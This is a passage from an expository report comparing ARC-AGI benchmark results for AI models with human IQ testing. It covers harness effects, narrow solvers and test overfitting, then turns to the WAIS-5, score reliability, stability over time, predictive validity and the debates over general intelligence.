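The harness can also change the ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% under the standard harness. With adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 100% to 97.7%. The standard harness is fairer in one sense, because it treats every company's model alike. But it discards a model's reasoning after each move, while human players can remember theirs, so the adapters give the better comparison with people.

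In that comparison, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar game efficiently once it starts playing. It doesn't settle whether the model is efficient by Chollet's definition, which also counts everything the system learned beforehand, and a language model's training text would take a person many lifetimes to read.

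### General intelligence or training for the test

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and describes its tests as measuring how far AI still is from that. It doesn't claim that a perfect score would prove a system has AGI. Still, people often treat ARC scores as a measure of general intelligence, and there are some reasons to do so. The scored tasks are private, so a model can't simply recall the answers. The best results also now come from general-purpose models that have improved at mathematics and programming over the same period.

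But much narrower systems have also done well. Mithil Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch on only ARC puzzles, for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks with a program that has no neural network and takes 30 seconds per task. In late 2025 the company Poetiq reached 75% on the same public tasks. According to The Decoder, its software had GPT-5.2 write a small program for each task, ran the program, corrected the errors and combined several attempts. Poetiq conceded the solver was specialised, but said the system behind it was general.

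The annual contest shows how much targeted effort can raise scores. Entrants must work offline with limited computing power, so they can't use the largest models. The winning team in 2025 scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that it relied heavily on artificially generated training puzzles. The winners that year needed hundreds of thousands of them. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%. Faisal counts 98,208 entries across that year's two contests. With so many entries, the winning score probably includes some luck, but with 120 private tasks, luck can explain only a few percentage points of the rise.

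Training an AI system on hundreds of thousands of similar puzzles is like coaching a person for a test. It works even if no private task has leaked, because the system learns the kinds of rule that the designers tend to use. *ARC Prize 2025* treats this as a form of overfitting, or fitting the test too closely. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think showed one sign of it when it used ARC's usual number for each colour in its reasoning, although the testers had not told it which numbers stood for which colours. People gain little from simply repeating a test more than three times, whereas a developer can keep generating new puzzles for as long as scores continue to rise.

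The versions also give less consistent results than tests of one general ability should. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small had identical scores on ARC-AGI-1 and were two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but scored 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Different harnesses may account for part of that gap. GPT-5.6 solved more than 90% of the grid puzzles in July but scored under 8% on the games. If the grid puzzles had measured a general ability to learn new skills, GPT-5.6 should have scored much higher on the games, even with an unhelpful harness.

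Low scores on these puzzles have been more informative than high ones. Some models passed difficult exams but failed puzzles that ordinary people could solve, so they either lacked some ability that people have or couldn't use it under the test conditions. Later models solved the puzzles and closed that gap, but they could still have had others. The designers also choose tasks that current models fail, so scores on each new version of the test start near zero, and the fast rise that follows partly reflects that choice.

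The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. The first scores will be the best evidence of how models handle unfamiliar problems, because developers will not yet have trained them on similar tasks.

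## How consistently IQ batteries rank people, and what the ranks predict

A person's score on pattern puzzles depends on both their reasoning and their skill at that kind of puzzle. An IQ battery reduces the effect of skill at any one kind of task by combining several kinds. The best-known battery for adults is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which the American psychologist David Wechsler introduced in 1955. Psychologists give it to one person at a time. Pearson published the fifth edition, the WAIS-5, in 2024.

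### From seven subtests to one number

The WAIS-5 has 20 short tests, called subtests, in five areas: verbal comprehension, visual-spatial ability, fluid reasoning, working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and processing speed. The seven subtests that count towards the IQ take about 45 minutes, according to Pearson's *WAIS-5 "By the numbers"* (2025).

| Subtest | What the person does |
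|---|---|
| Similarities | says what two things have in common |
| Vocabulary | explains what words mean |
| Block Design | copies a pattern with coloured blocks |
| Matrix Reasoning | completes a pattern, as in Raven's test |
| Figure Weights | chooses the shapes that balance a pair of scales |
| Digit Sequencing | hears some numbers and repeats them in ascending order |
| Coding | copies the symbols that go with a row of numbers, against the clock |

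The makers had to decide how much each area should count, as athletics officials did for the decathlon, and a different choice would rank some people differently. They took two subtests each from verbal comprehension and fluid reasoning and one from each of the other areas. Pearson's *Test framework, revision goals, and general practice issues* gives several reasons for not taking two from every area, including that the chosen mixture predicts outcomes such as school achievement better and produces smaller differences between racial and ethnic groups.

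To score the test, the psychologist compares a person's raw points on each subtest with those of people of the same age in Pearson's reference sample of 2,020. This gives a scaled score for each subtest, with an average of 10 and an SD of 3. The psychologist then adds the seven scaled scores and uses a table to convert the total into an IQ, with an average of 100 and an SD of 15.

An IQ can be further from average than any of the subtest scores it is based on. Someone who scores 13 on all seven subtests is one SD above average on each, which is equivalent to 115 on the IQ scale. If the subtests correlate .50 with each other, that person's IQ will be about 120, because few people do that well on everything.

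IQ compares people with others of the same age, so a 75-year-old can solve fewer problems than a 25-year-old and have the same IQ. The scale's equal steps come from an assumed bell curve, as on Ayres's spelling scale. An IQ of 130 places a person above about 98% of their age group. It doesn't mean they are 30% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100, because the scale has no true zero.

### The error in one score

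IQs are among the most reliable scores in psychology. The *WISC-V Score Report*, a sample report for the Wechsler scale for children, lists a standard error of measurement of 3 points for the IQ, which implies a reliability of .96. The scores for the five areas have reliabilities of .86 to .94. Another sample report from Pearson implies reliabilities of .80 to .94 for single subtests.

The adult test is similar. Pearson's *WAIS-5 Score Report* (2024) gives a standard error of 4.5 points for verbal comprehension, which corresponds to a reliability of .91. In the previous adult edition, the IQ was based on ten subtests and had a reliability of .98.

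Most of these figures come from a single sitting. When children took the whole test twice, the correlation between their two IQs was lower, at .92 after a statistical correction, according to Pearson's *Wechsler Intelligence Test for Children, Fifth Edition (WISC-V)*. That corresponds to a standard error of about 4.2 points instead of 3.

Pearson also prints a 95% range around each score. The person in the adult report has a verbal score of 124 and a range of 115 to 130, which extends nine points down but only six up. The range is lopsided because true scores of 119 are more common than true scores of 129, so someone who scores 124 is more likely to have had good luck than bad.

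The data that Robison and colleagues collected from Texas students show where the error comes from. The average retest correlation was .63, and 15 of the 24 tests fell below .70. The researchers then fitted a model that divides the variation in scores into four parts. On an average test, the shares were:

| Source of the differences between people | Share |
|---|---|
| Stable ability that similar tests also measure | 46% |
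| Something stable but specific to the one test | 18% |
| The particular day | 3% |
| Random error | 32% |

The particular day mattered very little, though students who turn up for four paid sessions probably have few really bad days. Random error and the peculiarities of each test mattered more. Averaging three tests of the same ability cuts the variation from each of these to a third, while the variation from stable ability stays the same. Stable ability then accounts for 70% of the total variation instead of 46%, and the expected retest correlation rises from about .65 to .79.

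### The same people years later

Schools and employers may rely on a score for years, so its stability over longer periods matters too. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 205 studies in which 87,408 people took mental tests more than once. For 20-year-olds retested five years later, the correlation between the two scores averaged .76 across all mental abilities. It was .80 for general intelligence, the closest match to an IQ, and .71 for fluid reasoning.

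Consider a 20-year-old with an IQ of 130, which is 30 points above average. With a correlation of .76, we should expect this person to be 0.76 × 30 = 23 points above average at 25, with a score of 123. With the figure for general intelligence, we should expect 124. People who start at 130 will spread out around that value, with a standard deviation of

15 × √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation. For a correlation of .80, this is 9 points. About two thirds of these people will therefore score between 115 and 133 the second time, and 95% between about 106 and 142. Only about one in four will score 130 or higher again.

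This fall is expected because some of those who scored 130 had good luck the first time and others have since been overtaken, not because bright people lose their ability. Other people move up to 130 from below, so the spread of scores stays the same. Part of the movement is measurement error and part is real change. In the studies that reported the reliability of their tests, the correlation for general intelligence was .83 before correcting for error and .89 after, so error explained a little over a third of the shortfall from a perfect 1.

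The stability of IQ scores is low in preschool children, rises steeply during childhood and levels off in late adolescence. Breit and colleagues used a correlation of .80 as the minimum for decisions about individuals. By that standard, an IQ score remains usable for nearly two years when measured at age 8, about four years at age 12 and about six years from age 18 onwards. A school that places a child in a special programme at 6 should therefore test the child again before long.

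The longest follow-ups come from Scotland, which set out to test every 11-year-old at school in 1932 and did the same with a new group in 1947. The second survey reached 70,805 of 75,252 children. Researchers later traced some of the participants in both surveys and gave them the same test in old age. Scores at 11 correlated .67 with scores 59 years later and .54 with scores 79 years later. Children who scored 130 would therefore average about 120 at 70 and 116 at 90, compared with others of the same age.

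In the 1947 survey, 1,208 children, chosen by birthday to represent the whole country, also took a broader IQ test alone with an examiner. At 77, 131 of them took further tests by telephone (Deary and Brett, 2015, *Predicting and retrodicting intelligence between childhood and old age*). Their childhood IQs correlated .72 with how well they could pronounce irregularly spelled words, but only .50 with a combined score for reasoning, memory and speed, so vocabulary apparently lasts better than quick thinking. These 131 had scored above the group's average as children, and people with dementia rarely take part in such studies, so the figures may not hold for the whole generation.

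Only about 4% of the samples that Breit and colleagues collected came from outside rich Western countries. *Instability in longitudinal childhood IQ scores of Guatemalan high SES individuals* (Mansukoski, Hogervorst and colleagues, 2019) reports contrary results from 42 former pupils of an expensive private school who had taken several IQ tests between the ages of 5 and 17. On average, a pupil's highest and lowest scores were 15 points apart, and for three pupils the gap was more than 30. The average of a person's childhood scores explained only 12% of the variation in scores on a two-minute reasoning test taken between the ages of 64 and 76.

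Some of this instability came from the tests. The school used five half-hour group tests, and their average scores differed by up to 8 points. The pupils averaged between three and four scores each. If a person takes three or four tests with a reliability of .80, the highest and lowest scores will be about 11 to 14 points apart on average, even if ability never changes. The study is therefore weak evidence that the pupils' abilities fluctuated, but it is a good reason not to rely on one short school test.

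### Where the precision runs out

A standard error of 3 or 4 points applies to a typical person who takes the whole battery under good conditions, but it is too small for very high and very low scores. In a sample of 2,020 people, about 46 should score 130 or higher and only three should score 145 or higher, spread over all adult ages. With so few people to compare against, the difference between an IQ of 145 and one of 155 depends mostly on the assumed bell curve.

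A test can also have too few hard questions for people of high ability or too few easy ones for people of low ability. Sixteen-year-olds can take either the adult or the children's test, and Pearson recommends the adult test for those of high ability and the children's test for those who seem below average.

The reliability figure doesn't measure systematic errors. For example, a recent immigrant may do badly on Vocabulary every time because the test is in English. The WAIS-5 offers a separate nonverbal score for such cases, although the person still has to understand the instructions.

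People may also make little effort because they are bored or hope that a low score will help them win compensation. Psychologists can check for this with tasks such as the Word Choice test in Pearson's *WAIS-5 & WMS-5 ACS Performance Validity Report* (2026). This memory test is so easy that a very low score suggests the person wasn't trying.

Very short tests are much less precise. The British health study UK Biobank gave half a million adults a few tasks on a touchscreen, and some 20,000 of them repeated the tasks about four years later. In *Cognitive Test Scores in UK Biobank* (2016), Lyall, Cullen and colleagues found that the two sets of scores correlated .65 on a two-minute reasoning test, .57 on reaction time and .16 on a card-matching memory game. When other participants played the memory game twice in a row, the correlation was still only .17, so the low correlation came from noise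 rather than changes in people's memories. Even on the reasoning test, Lyall and colleagues would count a change in a person's score as real only if it was at least 4 questions out of 13.

Comparisons between a person's strengths and weaknesses are also imprecise. The sample person in Pearson's *WAIS-5 A&NZ Score Report* (2025), the version for Australia and New Zealand, scored 125 for verbal comprehension, 103 for visual-spatial ability and 105 for fluid reasoning. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 7. Chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of about 14 points or more. The verbal advantage is probably real, but the two-point gap between the other scores could easily be due to chance.

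Even the 14-point rule is too lenient when someone searches the whole profile for gaps. Five area scores make ten pairs to compare, and a person who is equally able in all five areas has more than a one-in-four chance of showing at least one gap that large.

### What a correlation means for one person and for many

Researchers usually use a correlation to report how well IQ predicts an outcome. The table below translates four correlations into more practical terms, assuming that scores and outcomes both follow bell curves.

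| Correlation | Chance that the higher scorer of two random people has the better outcome | Chance that someone with an IQ of 130 has a below-average outcome | Share of the top fifth of scorers with above-average outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| .2 | 56% | 34% | 61% |
| .3 | 60% | 26% | 67% |
| .5 | 67% | 12% | 78% |
| .8 | 80% | less than 1% | 95% |

With a correlation of .3, a college choosing between two random applicants by IQ alone will pick the weaker one 40% of the time. If it admits the top fifth of a large pool, about 67% of those it admits will do better than the average applicant, compared with 50% if it had chosen at random. Many applicants it rejects would still have done better than some of those it admits.

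### School

IQ predicts success at school better than almost anything else. In *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, Deary, Cox and Hill (2021) report correlations of up to .8 between test scores at about 11 and national exam results at 16. The .8 figure comes from a study of more than 70,000 English children that compared a general factor from several ability tests with a general factor from many exams. Combining scores in this way cancelled out much of the random error.

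Grades in ordinary classes are harder to predict, partly because they also depend on effort and on who marks the work. In a 2015 meta-analysis of about 105,000 pupils, Roth and colleagues found an average correlation of .44 between intelligence and grades, or .54 after correcting for measurement error and for samples with an unusually narrow range of ability.

The strong link is unsurprising. Alfred Binet designed the first successful intelligence test in France in 1905 to find children who would struggle at school, and modern batteries still contain tasks that resemble schoolwork. Schooling also raises test scores a little, so the influence probably runs in both directions.

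### The dispute over job performance

For many years, the standard figure for the correlation between test scores and job performance was .51, which the American psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. It applied to jobs of medium complexity and came from an earlier analysis of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. The figure was .58 for professional and managerial jobs and .23 for unskilled ones. All three figures were higher than the correlations researchers had observed between test scores and supervisors' ratings, because Hunter had corrected the observed correlations for two problems.

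An example with invented numbers shows how much the corrections matter. Suppose employees' test scores correlate .25 with their supervisors' ratings. Supervisors often disagree with each other, so suppose the ratings have a reliability of only .60. Dividing .25 by √.60 gives .32, an estimate of the correlation with performance if the ratings had no random error. Employers also don't hire everyone who applies. If employees' scores vary only two thirds as much as applicants' scores, correcting for that raises the estimate from .32 to .46.

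In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that researchers had routinely made the second correction too large. Most of the studies had tested people already in the job, whom employers had hired by some other method. Suppose a firm hires the best tenth of its applicants by interview, and interview results correlate .3 with test scores. The new employees' test scores will then vary only about 4% less than the applicants' scores, so there is very little to correct. Sackett and colleagues recommended leaving out the correction unless researchers had good evidence of how much the range had narrowed. Their revised figure for mental ability was .31, lower than the .42 for structured interviews.

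In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that the range of scores can narrow a great deal even in studies of existing employees, so leaving out the correction makes the estimate too low. In the interview example, if the firm's hiring method correlated .7 with the test instead of .3, its employees' scores would vary 23% less than the applicants'. Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran also objected to the revision. Sackett and colleagues answered that researchers should not fill a gap in the data with an assumed figure. In 2024 Sackett and another group of colleagues analysed 113 studies from this century and found an average correlation of only .22 between test scores and job performance after corrections.

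The recent evidence favours a correlation of .2 or .3 between test scores and job performance over one of .5, although .31 may be too low for employers who already selected strictly for ability. Both sides agree that people with higher scores tend to do better at work, but they disagree about how much an employer gains by using the test. If a firm hires the top fifth of its applicants by test score, the new employees will perform 0.71 standard deviations above the applicants' average if the correlation is .51, and 0.43 above it if the correlation is .31.

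### Health

People who score higher in childhood or youth also tend to live longer. According to Deary and colleagues, scoring 15 IQ points higher goes with a 20–25% lower risk of dying, or of developing various illnesses, over the following decades. Some of the studies behind this estimate cover millions of people. If 20 in every 100 people with an IQ of 100 die over some period, we should expect about 15 or 16 in every 100 people with an IQ of 115 to die over the same period.

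The correlation between childhood scores and death is only about .15 to .2. Between two groups of 100,000 people, that would still mean a difference of 4,000 or 5,000 deaths, which matters a great deal to a health service. A patient's childhood score gives a doctor little help in predicting how long that patient will live, and knowing whether the patient smokes would help more. The correlation also doesn't prove that intelligence itself protects people, because those with higher scores tend to come from richer families, stay longer in education and get safer jobs.

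## What an IQ score measures: the disputes over general intelligence

An IQ score combines performance on tasks as different as explaining words and copying patterns with blocks, and it predicts school results well. Psychologists still disagree about whether it measures a single attribute. Some think one general mental ability contributes to performance on every task. Others think an IQ score only summarises many separate abilities, as a decathlon total summarises ten events.

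### One factor in many tests

The dispute began when the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks with their ability to tell musical notes apart, in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). At one preparatory school, marks in classics correlated .83 with marks in French and .66 with pitch discrimination. Marks in English correlated .67 with marks in French and .54 with pitch discrimination. The other correlations were all positive too.

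The ratios between correlations were also roughly constant across subjects. Classics correlated 1.26 times as strongly with French as with pitch, and English 1.24 times. If there is a single common factor, each correlation is the product of two subjects' loadings on it, so this ratio should be the same for every subject. For mathematics it was 1.49, but we should expect some scatter with only a few dozen boys. Spearman concluded that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and later called the common factor g.

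Larger data sets showed that one factor is not enough to explain how test scores correlate. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than with a test of mentally rotating shapes (Kovacs and Conway, 2019). Psychologists therefore added narrower factors. In 1993 the American psychologist John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 data sets, in which he arranged abilities on three levels, with dozens of narrow skills at the bottom, a handful of broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and g at the top.

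Conway, Kovacs and colleagues write in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021) that g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi puts the usual figure closer to a third. Some of the difference comes from how g is calculated. A first principal component includes some of the variance specific to each test, so when it accounts for 37% of the variance, a single factor fitted to the same tests may account for only 30%.

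Different test batteries yield almost the same g. In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues analysed three batteries taken by the same 436 adults and found that the three general factors were completely correlated. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the analysis with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. Nearly all the correlations between general factors were .95 or higher. The exceptions, as low as .77, involved a battery of just four similar pattern tasks, so batteries need varied tasks to yield the same g. These figures exclude measurement error, so actual IQ scores from different batteries will agree less closely.

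### The case for a real general ability

Some of this agreement follows from the algebra of factor analysis. If all the tests in a battery correlate positively, factor analysis will always find a general factor, whatever caused the correlations. Shalizi generated random sets of positive correlations between five imaginary tests, and a single factor described 47% of the variance on average. With correlations no higher than .5, it described 29%. Borsboom's objection to treating a large first component as proof of general intelligence therefore applies to a large general factor too.

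*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looks for a similar factor in AI benchmark scores. It distinguishes psychometric g from psychological g. Psychometric g is the statistical factor, which hardly anyone disputes. Psychological g would be something in people that causes them to do well or badly on all the tests.

The psychologist Arthur Jensen, the best-known defender of psychological g, called it "a distillate of the common source of individual differences in all mental tests". Defenders of this view point to several findings that the algebra does not guarantee. More complex tasks tend to depend more on g. For example, repeating digits backwards correlates more strongly with g than repeating them forwards. Test scores are also partly heritable, and they predict results at school and at work, with most of the prediction coming from what the tests have in common. People with larger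 brains score somewhat higher on average. *A gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025), a defence of Spearman, gives a correlation between brain size and test scores of about .4 for adults, though a large meta-analysis in 2015 found .24.

In December 1994 the American sociologist Linda Gottfredson published a statement in the *Wall Street Journal* that 52 researchers had signed. It described intelligence as a very general capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly, and is "not merely book learning, a narrow academic skill, or test-taking smarts". Gottfredson had invited 131 researchers to sign. Of the 100 who replied in time, 48 declined, for various reasons. The statement is therefore evidence of wide support for this view, but not of agreement among all experts.

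Defenders of g have no agreed account of what it is. Researchers have proposed mental speed, working memory, brain size and the brain's capacity to change, but *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) reports that none has been generally accepted as the single cause. Kovacs and Conway argue that without such an account, saying that g explains the correlations only restates that the tests correlate.

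### How separate processes can look like one ability

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that a general factor can appear without a general ability. He later proposed that each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, which he called bonds, and that two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

Suppose, for example, that each score is the sum of six independent processes that vary equally between people.

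| Test | Shared processes it uses | Processes only this test uses |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | A, B, C | 3 |
| Arithmetic | A, B, D | 3 |
| Block patterns | A, C, D | 3 |
| Memory for digits | B, C, D | 3 |

Any two tests share two of their six processes, so their correlation is 2/6, or .33. The first principal component accounts for 50% of the variance, similar to g in real batteries. A one-factor model with a loading of .58 for every test reproduces all the correlations exactly, even though no process contributes to all four tests.

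The total score is still informative here, since it correlates .87 with the sum of A, B, C and D. But two people can get the same total with different strengths, one in A and B and the other in C and D.

Thomson's own model is more general. If one test samples 40% of all the bonds at random and another samples 60%, we should expect 24% of the bonds to be in both. The expected correlation is

√(0.40 × 0.60) = .49

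This is the product of √0.40 and √0.60, so each test behaves as if it had a fixed loading on one common factor. Shalizi simulated 11 tests that drew on 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which contributed to every test. One factor described 48% of the variance in that run and 29% on average over a thousand runs. The simulated scores also passed a statistical check for having only one factor. Scores from real test batteries fail this check, so the simple sampling model makes g look stronger than it is.

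Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck raised other objections. Some very narrow tests depend heavily on g, although they should need few bonds. Scanning a picture and scanning one's memory look unrelated but correlate strongly, whereas repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Brain damage can destroy one specific ability and leave the rest intact. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, doubt that all these findings are robust.

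Tredoux objects that Thomson's bonds are just general intelligence "sliced and diced into pieces". If every bond can help with every test, the number of bonds a person has is itself a general ability. This criticism is fair for the version in which tests sample from one common pool, but weaker for the example above, where each shared process is useless for one of the tests. Thomson also never explained what a bond was or how the mind would coordinate thousands of them.

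### Abilities that help each other grow

van der Maas and colleagues offered a different explanation, which they called mutualism. They compared the mind to a lake. Clean water, plentiful plants and varied fish may go together in some lakes because each helps the others, without any single cause of lake quality. Similarly, a child with a large vocabulary may find it easier to learn to reason, and a child who reasons well may work out the meanings of more words.

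In their model, each ability grows quickly at first and then levels off. Its final level is

own limit + the sum of (strength of help × final level of each other ability)

The limits differ between people for genetic and environmental reasons, and a person's limits for different abilities can be independent. Suppose a child's vocabulary and reasoning each have a limit of 10, and each ability helps the other with a strength of 0.2. Both abilities then level off at 12.5. If a second child has a vocabulary limit of 14 but the same reasoning limit, vocabulary reaches 16.7 and reasoning reaches 13.3. The second child ends up better at reasoning only because of a better vocabulary. Across many children with independent and equally variable limits, the two abilities would correlate at .38.

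The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that if mutual help creates the general factor (g), then g should be weak in small children and strengthen as they grow, but it seems stable from about age three. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan disputed the premise of his argument.

### Attention as a bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway revised Thomson's idea into process overlap theory. They identify the most widely shared processes as executive processes, which keep a person focused on a goal and block out distractions. Tests that require more of this control, such as remembering the last word of each sentence while reading several sentences, predict reasoning scores better than tests that require little of it, such as remembering a list of words. There are several executive processes, and no single one has to contribute to every test.

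The theory also assumes that strength in one area can't make up for failure in another. Suppose a spatial puzzle requires both executive control and spatial skill. Someone with a 90% chance of meeting the demands on control and an 80% chance of meeting the spatial demands has a 72% chance of solving the puzzle (0.90 × 0.80). If the chance of meeting the demands on control were only 50%, the chance of solving the puzzle would be 40%, and even perfect spatial skill would raise it only to 50%. People with weak executive control therefore tend to do badly on many kinds of tests, while the results of people with strong control depend more on their specific skills.

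This would explain why scores on different tests correlate more strongly among people of low ability than among people of high ability. It would also explain why a person's worst performances on a task predict g better than their best, since lapses of attention cause many of the worst.

The theory's weak point is that psychologists don't agree on what the executive processes are or how to measure them. Conway and colleagues compared a simulation of the theory with three existing data sets on executive control, and the patterns did not match. They mainly blamed the methods of the earlier studies. Measurement was also a problem with the Texas students, because tests of attention control were hard to tell apart from tests of mental speed.

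### What could separate the explanations

Correlations from a single round of testing can't show which model is right. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) found Thomson's model and Spearman's statistically indistinguishable, and a mutualism model with equally strong links produces exactly the same correlations as a single factor. Other kinds of evidence might better distinguish the models.

One approach is to look for tests that use only some of the processes. The economics blog Noahpinion (2013) points out that if there were two independent abilities, most tests would draw on both and so correlate positively. A single pair of uncorrelated tests, each drawing on only one ability, would look like a statistical accident. Researchers would need many such tests of each ability, but test makers tend to discard tests that don't correlate with the rest.

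Another is to follow people over time. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 24 on vocabulary and pattern puzzles, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later (*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, 2017). People with larger vocabularies improved more on the puzzles, and people who were better at the puzzles gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these results far better than a single growing g did, and better than the theory that people use reasoning ability to acquire knowledge.

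But random error alone would produce some of this pattern. Someone with a strong vocabulary and an unluckily low puzzle score will probably do better on the puzzles next time, even if vocabulary has no effect on reasoning. Because the study used only two tests on two occasions, it supports mutualism but doesn't rule out other causes of growth.

The clearest evidence would come from improving one ability and seeing what else improves. Mutualism predicts small gains in other abilities as they develop. Thomson's account predicts gains in tests that use the improved process. If a separate g causes the correlations, training one skill should leave scores on most other tests unchanged, while anything that raised g should improve them all. In practice, training usually helps only with closely related tasks. In 2015 Stuart Ritchie and colleagues reported on 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence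 test at 11 and again at about 70. Those with more schooling did better in old age than their childhood scores predicted, but the benefit appeared on particular tests and did not seem to result from higher g. This is some evidence against strong mutualism, though weak links between abilities would be hard to detect.

The explanations can also be combined, and van der Maas and colleagues think that a general cause, sampling and mutual help may all contribute. In *More than "just 1 g"?*, Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) argue for two general factors to explain the old puzzle of why fluid reasoning is the broad ability almost indistinguishable from g, while the single tests with the highest loadings are often those of vocabulary and knowledge. Their proposal is too new for anyone to have tested it independently.

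### Are the tests too narrow?

All these explanations take the choice of tests for granted. The philosopher Devin Sanchez Curry argues in *IQ tests are back and as dangerous as ever* that test makers created much of the agreement between tests by dropping questions that didn't correlate with the others. The remaining questions are mostly abstract, have one right answer and allow no tools or help from friends. Curry concludes that IQ tests measure analytical intelligence, are poor guides to creativity and judgment, and don't measure prudence or wisdom at all.

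Two American psychologists built theories on similar objections. Howard Gardner proposed in 1983 that people have several separate intelligences, including musical, bodily and interpersonal ones. Robert Sternberg argued that creative and practical ability matter as much as analytical ability. In a study of American students, he and his colleagues predicted college grades more accurately when they added tests of creative and practical ability to school grades and admission test scores.

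Gottfredson replied that Sternberg's evidence for a separate practical intelligence came from a few small studies of particular occupations. Beth Visser and colleagues tested Gardner's theory in 2006 by giving 200 adults two tests for each of eight intelligences. The language, logic, spatial, nature and interpersonal tests all loaded substantially on one general factor, while the musical and bodily tests loaded less on it. Gardner objected that short tests of this kind rely on language and logic whatever they are supposed to measure.

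There is little evidence that the abilities to reason with words, numbers and shapes are unrelated. Curry's criticism is still largely valid, because a factor can't represent abilities that nobody tested. Even if an IQ score accurately measures what the tests have in common, it may be a poor measure of everything people mean by "intelligent".

### Differences between people and the mind of one person

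A factor that describes how people differ doesn't necessarily describe how any one of them thinks. Skilled typists are faster than beginners and make fewer mistakes, so across people, speed and accuracy go together. But when any one typist speeds up, they make more mistakes.

Shalizi gives the example of cars. Across models, price, engine size, length, weight and horsepower are positively related, and their main factor is roughly the size of the car, but no single part of a car produces its size. Borsboom and the Dutch psychologist Peter Molenaar have similarly argued that a general factor across people is not evidence of a general mechanism in each person's head.

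In a study published in 2020, Florian Schmiedek and colleagues gave 101 young adults the same nine mental tasks on about 100 days. Differences in scores between people showed the usual general factor. That factor was much weaker in the day-to-day changes in each person's scores, and the pattern of those changes differed from one person to another.

Defenders of g can accept this, because Jensen defined g as a source of differences between people. A college that compares applicants doesn't need to know whether each one has a general reasoning mechanism. The result matters more to anyone who wants to explain how a particular person solved a problem, or to find where in the brain g operates. Daily ups and downs may also have different causes from lasting differences in ability, so the study doesn't rule out a lasting general ability.

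### Are the steps on the scale real?

The equal steps of the IQ scale depend on an assumed bell curve. The Australian psychologist Joel Michell questions a more basic assumption, that intelligence comes in amounts at all. He argues that psychologists have mostly taken this for granted, and that researchers should test it before treating intelligence as a quantity.

A researcher can run such a test without assuming a curve. Suppose Anna does as well on hard words as Ben does on easy ones. Then the gap in ability between them equals the gap in difficulty between the hard and easy words. If Ben also does as well on the hard words as Carl does on the easy ones, the gap between Ben and Carl is the same size. To check that these gaps are real quantities, the researcher repeats the comparison with other pairs of words. If the two gaps are unequal with the new words, the abilities don't add up as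 lengths do.

Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied that item response models already include the assumption that ability is a quantity, so a poor fit is evidence against that assumption. This only partly answers Michell's objection, because a good fit doesn't establish how the steps are spaced. Neither side's argument affects the order of the scores much. The objection is a bigger problem for statements such as "the gap between 100 and 115 is as large as the gap between 130 and 145".

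### When a whole generation scores higher

IQ scores are also hard to compare across decades, because average performance on the tests has risen. In 1984 the New Zealand political scientist James Flynn showed that Americans' average IQ, measured against fixed norms, had risen by nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Researchers have since found similar rises in many countries. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined data from almost four million people in 31 countries and estimated a rise of 2.8 points per decade over about a century. Their estimates were 4.1 points for fluid reasoning and 2.1 for acquired knowledge.

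At a gain of 2.8 points per decade, people from 80 years ago would average about 78 on today's norms. About 30% of them would score below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability, compared with about 2% today. It is hard to believe that so many of our great-grandparents were intellectually disabled, so a given score probably meant something different then.

Measurement invariance is the condition that would make the two generations comparable. It requires that people of equal ability have the same expected score on each subtest, whichever group they belong to. In a factor model,

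expected subtest score = starting level + loading × ability

and both the starting level and the loading must be the same in each group. Suppose three subtests have loadings of .8, .6 and .4. If average ability rises by half a standard deviation and nothing else changes, scores should rise by .40, .30 and .20 standard deviations. If they actually rise by .10, .30 and .70, a rise in that one ability can't be the whole explanation.

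The real gains were similarly uneven. Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 points on the Similarities subtest, but only 4 on Vocabulary and 2 on Arithmetic. Vocabulary usually has one of the highest loadings on g, so it should have shown one of the largest gains if g had risen.

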